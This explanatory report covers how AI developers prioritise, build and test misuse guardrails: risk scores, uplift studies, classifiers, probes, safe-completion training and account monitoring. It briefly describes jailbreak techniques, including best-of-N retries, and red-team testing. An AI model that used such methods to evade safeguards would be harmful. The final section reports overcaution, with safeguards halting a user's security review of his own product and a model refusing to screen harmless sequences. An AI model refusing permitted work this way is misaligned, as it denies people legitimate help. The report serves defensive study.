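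The chance of success assumes that the person is using the AI system without the guardrail. Uplift here means the share of that success that depends on the AI. The last factor is the share of this harm that the guardrail would prevent.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation to argue that a hypothetical AI system is safe enough to release. The calculation multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI. Experts supply most of the inputs, and red teams measure how much the safeguards would slow an attacker.

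The table applies the score to the same two harms, again with invented numbers.

| Factor | Scams | Biological weapons | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100,000 | 20 | Company counts and police records for scams, mostly expert estimates for weapons |
| Chance of success without the guardrail | 10% | 0.01% | Scammers' and victims' records, or capability tests and expert judgement |
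| Share of success due to AI | 20% | 80% | Experiments comparing people with and without AI |
| Severity of one success | 1 | 5,000,000 | Victims' losses and injuries, or expert judgement |
| Share the guardrail would stop | 50% | 50% | Red-team attacks and tests on real wording |
| Priority score | 1,000 | 4,000 | |

Biological weapons rank first, but the least certain number in their score is the chance that an attempt to make one would succeed. If that chance were ten times as high, the score would be 40,000. If it were a tenth as high, the score would be 400 and scams would rank first. The order changes when the chance is about 1 in 40,000, and the team could not determine from chat logs whether the true chance is above or below that.

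A tenfold error in any other factor would have the same effect, because the score multiplies the factors together. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but they warn against relying on results that are sensitive to its details. Here, plausible numbers reverse the order of the two harms, so the team has a good reason to keep working on both.

Opt-in logs can supply realistic wording for testing what share of requests a guardrail stops, and threat reports can help experts estimate the chance of success and the uplift.

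"Attempt" must also mean the same thing throughout the calculation. Clymer and colleagues count a novice's project as one attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. A team would greatly exaggerate the risk if it counted every message as an attempt but used the chance that a whole project succeeds.

The score measures the value of the whole guardrail, which may differ from the value of more training. Suppose 1,000 more examples in each category would raise the share of scams the guardrail stops by ten percentage points, but the share of biological attempts it stops by only one. The extra scam examples would be worth 200 points and the biological ones 80, even though biological weapons have the higher total score.

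Multiplying the factors can also hide a harm that nobody has measured, because entering zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues avoid this by adding the factors in their risk score. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but it doesn't estimate expected damage. To estimate damage, a team should multiply the factors and use a range instead of zero for any that are unknown.

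### Measuring uplift

Red-team tests usually can't provide an estimate of the uplift factor. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that these tests tend to end once a model produces harmful output, without checking whether a person could use that output or could have found it through a web search.

They propose experiments with three conditions. In one, people work without AI but with ordinary tools such as search engines. In another, the AI works alone, and in the last, people work with the AI. Uplift is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it:

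U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 1 means the AI adds nothing. If people always fail without AI but sometimes succeed with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has given people a new ability.

The priority score should use the share of success due to AI instead of the ratio U, because with the ratio, an AI that added nothing would still get a positive score. If performance means the chance of success, that share is 1 − 1/U. A U of 1.25 gives the 20% used for scams above, and a U of 5 gives the 80% used for biological weapons.

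Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers have to use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking how well performance on a safe task predicts performance on similar ones, for example by requiring that it explain more than a quarter of the variation. A task could meet that threshold and still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and extending the result to a dangerous task would add more uncertainty.

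They also argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so an experiment should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters. They give a U of 5 as an example. That threshold may suit catastrophic risks, but it is far too high for common ones. In the invented example, AI raises scammers' success by only a quarter, which still means 2,000 more successful scams a year.

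Vaccaro and colleagues find problems such as small samples and missing control groups in existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Companies also use cases of actual misuse to estimate uplift. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), investigators consider how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This evidence comes from real offenders, but investigators have to guess what the same people would have managed without AI.

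### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show that a guardrail can work without any log of misuse. Staff write a "constitution" that lists what the classifier should allow and block. Under the chemical weapons rules, for example, a model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help purify restricted ones. An uncensored model then writes requests and answers on each subject, and further steps translate them, paraphrase them or turn them into jailbreaks. For the original version, Anthropic collected harmless requests from contractors instead of using customers' conversations.

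The prototype was very hard to break but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version focused on chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With these classifiers, Claude refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

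The 2026 system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, reads each answer together with the request that produced it. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of queries were false alarms.

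This figure is a smaller improvement than it looks when Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier 0.38%, a nearly eightfold drop. Their own version of the older system flagged only 0.073% of real traffic, and two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The larger gain was in efficiency, since the final system needed 3.5% of the extra computing power that the older one did. It may also be harder to break, since testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, although one discovery is too few for a precise rate.

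These results are good evidence that synthetic examples can protect against a rare harm without blocking many ordinary users. They don't show that the same method would work for fraud, where a request may contain nothing that a written rule could forbid.

### Different mixes for training and testing

A team can make a rare harm much more common in the training data than it expects it to be in real traffic, but it then has to adjust the threshold at which the guardrail acts. Suppose half of the training examples are harmful, but only 1 in 1,000 real requests is. If the examples of each kind are realistic, a real request that the classifier scores as 50% likely to be harmful has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, because the score reflects the even mix in training. A team that blocked everything scored above 50% could block many innocent people.

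Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks, using different prompts to train them and to set their thresholds (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The training data included attacks, harmless requests that resembled attacks, and unrelated harmless material, some of it real user traffic with personal information removed. When setting the thresholds, the researchers gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on unrelated harmless material. The final tests added kinds of data absent from the training data, such as existing jailbreaks and very long conversations.

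WildChat is much more useful for setting thresholds than for estimating which harms are common. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's real traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. WildChat therefore overstated the refusal rate, but by less than a factor of three. A team without its own traffic could start with WildChat and adjust the threshold after release.

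Testing on realistic traffic alone isn't enough, because a random sample may contain hardly any biological weapons requests and few of the harmless requests that look most like attacks. Guardrails can fail badly on unusual harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench*, one detector wrongly flagged about 92% of harmless prompts after the researchers added an opening that resembled an official instruction. A team therefore needs a random sample to estimate everyday false alarms, and separate test sets for each harm and its harmless lookalikes.

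### Judging the answer instead of the intent

OpenAI has tried to make its models depend less on guessing what a user wants. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how its o3 model answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information. The model had learned to react to the wording, although the answer would have been equally dangerous either way.

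Under the newer method, called safe completion, the model earns a reward based on its answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A very helpful answer that seriously breaks the rules gets a safety score of 0 and earns no reward. A safe answer that withholds dangerous details can still earn a good reward if it helps in another way. The model is still supposed to refuse if a user openly states a harmful aim.

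OpenAI used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to ambiguous requests than the model trained to refuse. It was about as safe on the rest, though slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think most of the extra failures were minor.

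Human reviewers compared the same two models on prompts about illegal or harmful behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%.

The results for released models are more dramatic but harder to interpret. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These are shares of the unsafe answers only, and the two models also differed in many ways besides their safety training.

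Safe completion also depends on knowing which details are dangerous. Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on groups of prompts that asked for help with the same task for harmless, unclear and malicious purposes. General answers to the unclear requests were often unsafe, since even an explanation without instructions can reveal a weak point. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, so its errors could affect these results.

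### Judging the account

Safe completion can't stop a scammer who asks for a love letter, but account-level detection can help by combining weak evidence from many requests.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to a scammer, and scammers are 1.5 times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request is very weak evidence that an account belongs to a scammer. If an account sends 20 of them, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300, which brings the probability to about 25%. That would justify a closer look, but a company that banned every such account would be wrong about three times out of four. The requests also may not be independent, since a translator for an honest dating agency could send the same 20.

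This kind of detection also helps against people who keep trying until a guardrail fails. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 independent tries have a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks one message at a time would still appear 99% effective, but monitoring the whole account would reveal nearly 300 blocked requests.

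The company has to keep conversations long enough to make these comparisons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began retaining business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5, because the most sophisticated misuse can span several sessions and accounts. Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept this. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that storing their data would have violated privacy requirements.

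Anthropic's system lets these customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. It automatically looks for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyberattacks, and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. The system entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It should work well when a thief or a dishonest employee misuses an honest company's account. It would be less useful if the customer were a front for criminals, because the criminals would receive the warnings. Anthropic may also learn less from flagged cases, since its own staff don't need to review them.

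A wrongful ban harms a user much more than one refused request, especially if the user's work depends on the account. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer temporarily suspends a suspicious user, then warns them, and bans them only if the behaviour continues. A person reviews the case before the developer reports anyone to the authorities. These steps give innocent users a chance to explain themselves, but they also give offenders more time.

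### Who loses when guardrails refuse too much

The mix of training data affects which innocent people a guardrail blocks. Training mainly on WildChat's flagged messages could teach it to treat sexual language as a sign of misuse. It would then be likely to block novelists, people with questions about sexual health, and victims trying to describe abuse, but it would not stop most fraudsters.

Security questions create a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests for help with defence. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work.

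Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that Anthropic's policy allows people to test systems they own. The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up protections against data retention. He finished the job with an open model. This is only one person's account, but an attacker could switch to an open model too, so the safeguard may have hindered an honest user more than it would hinder a criminal.

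Average refusal rates can hide such losses. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers raised false alarms more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 harmless sequences and 57 toxin stand-ins, even though screening is meant to prevent misuse. Biologists make up a small share of users, so a company could block much of their work and still report a very low overall refusal rate.

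The priority score leaves out the harm done by false alarms, so a guardrail that blocked every message would get the highest possible score. A team can correct this by subtracting that harm from the score. If the scam guardrail in the example wrongly refused 200,000 requests a year, and each refusal did a hundredth as much harm as a successful scam, the team would subtract 2,000 points. That is twice the guardrail's score of 1,000, so the team should collect more harmless requests that resemble scams before it adds more scam examples.
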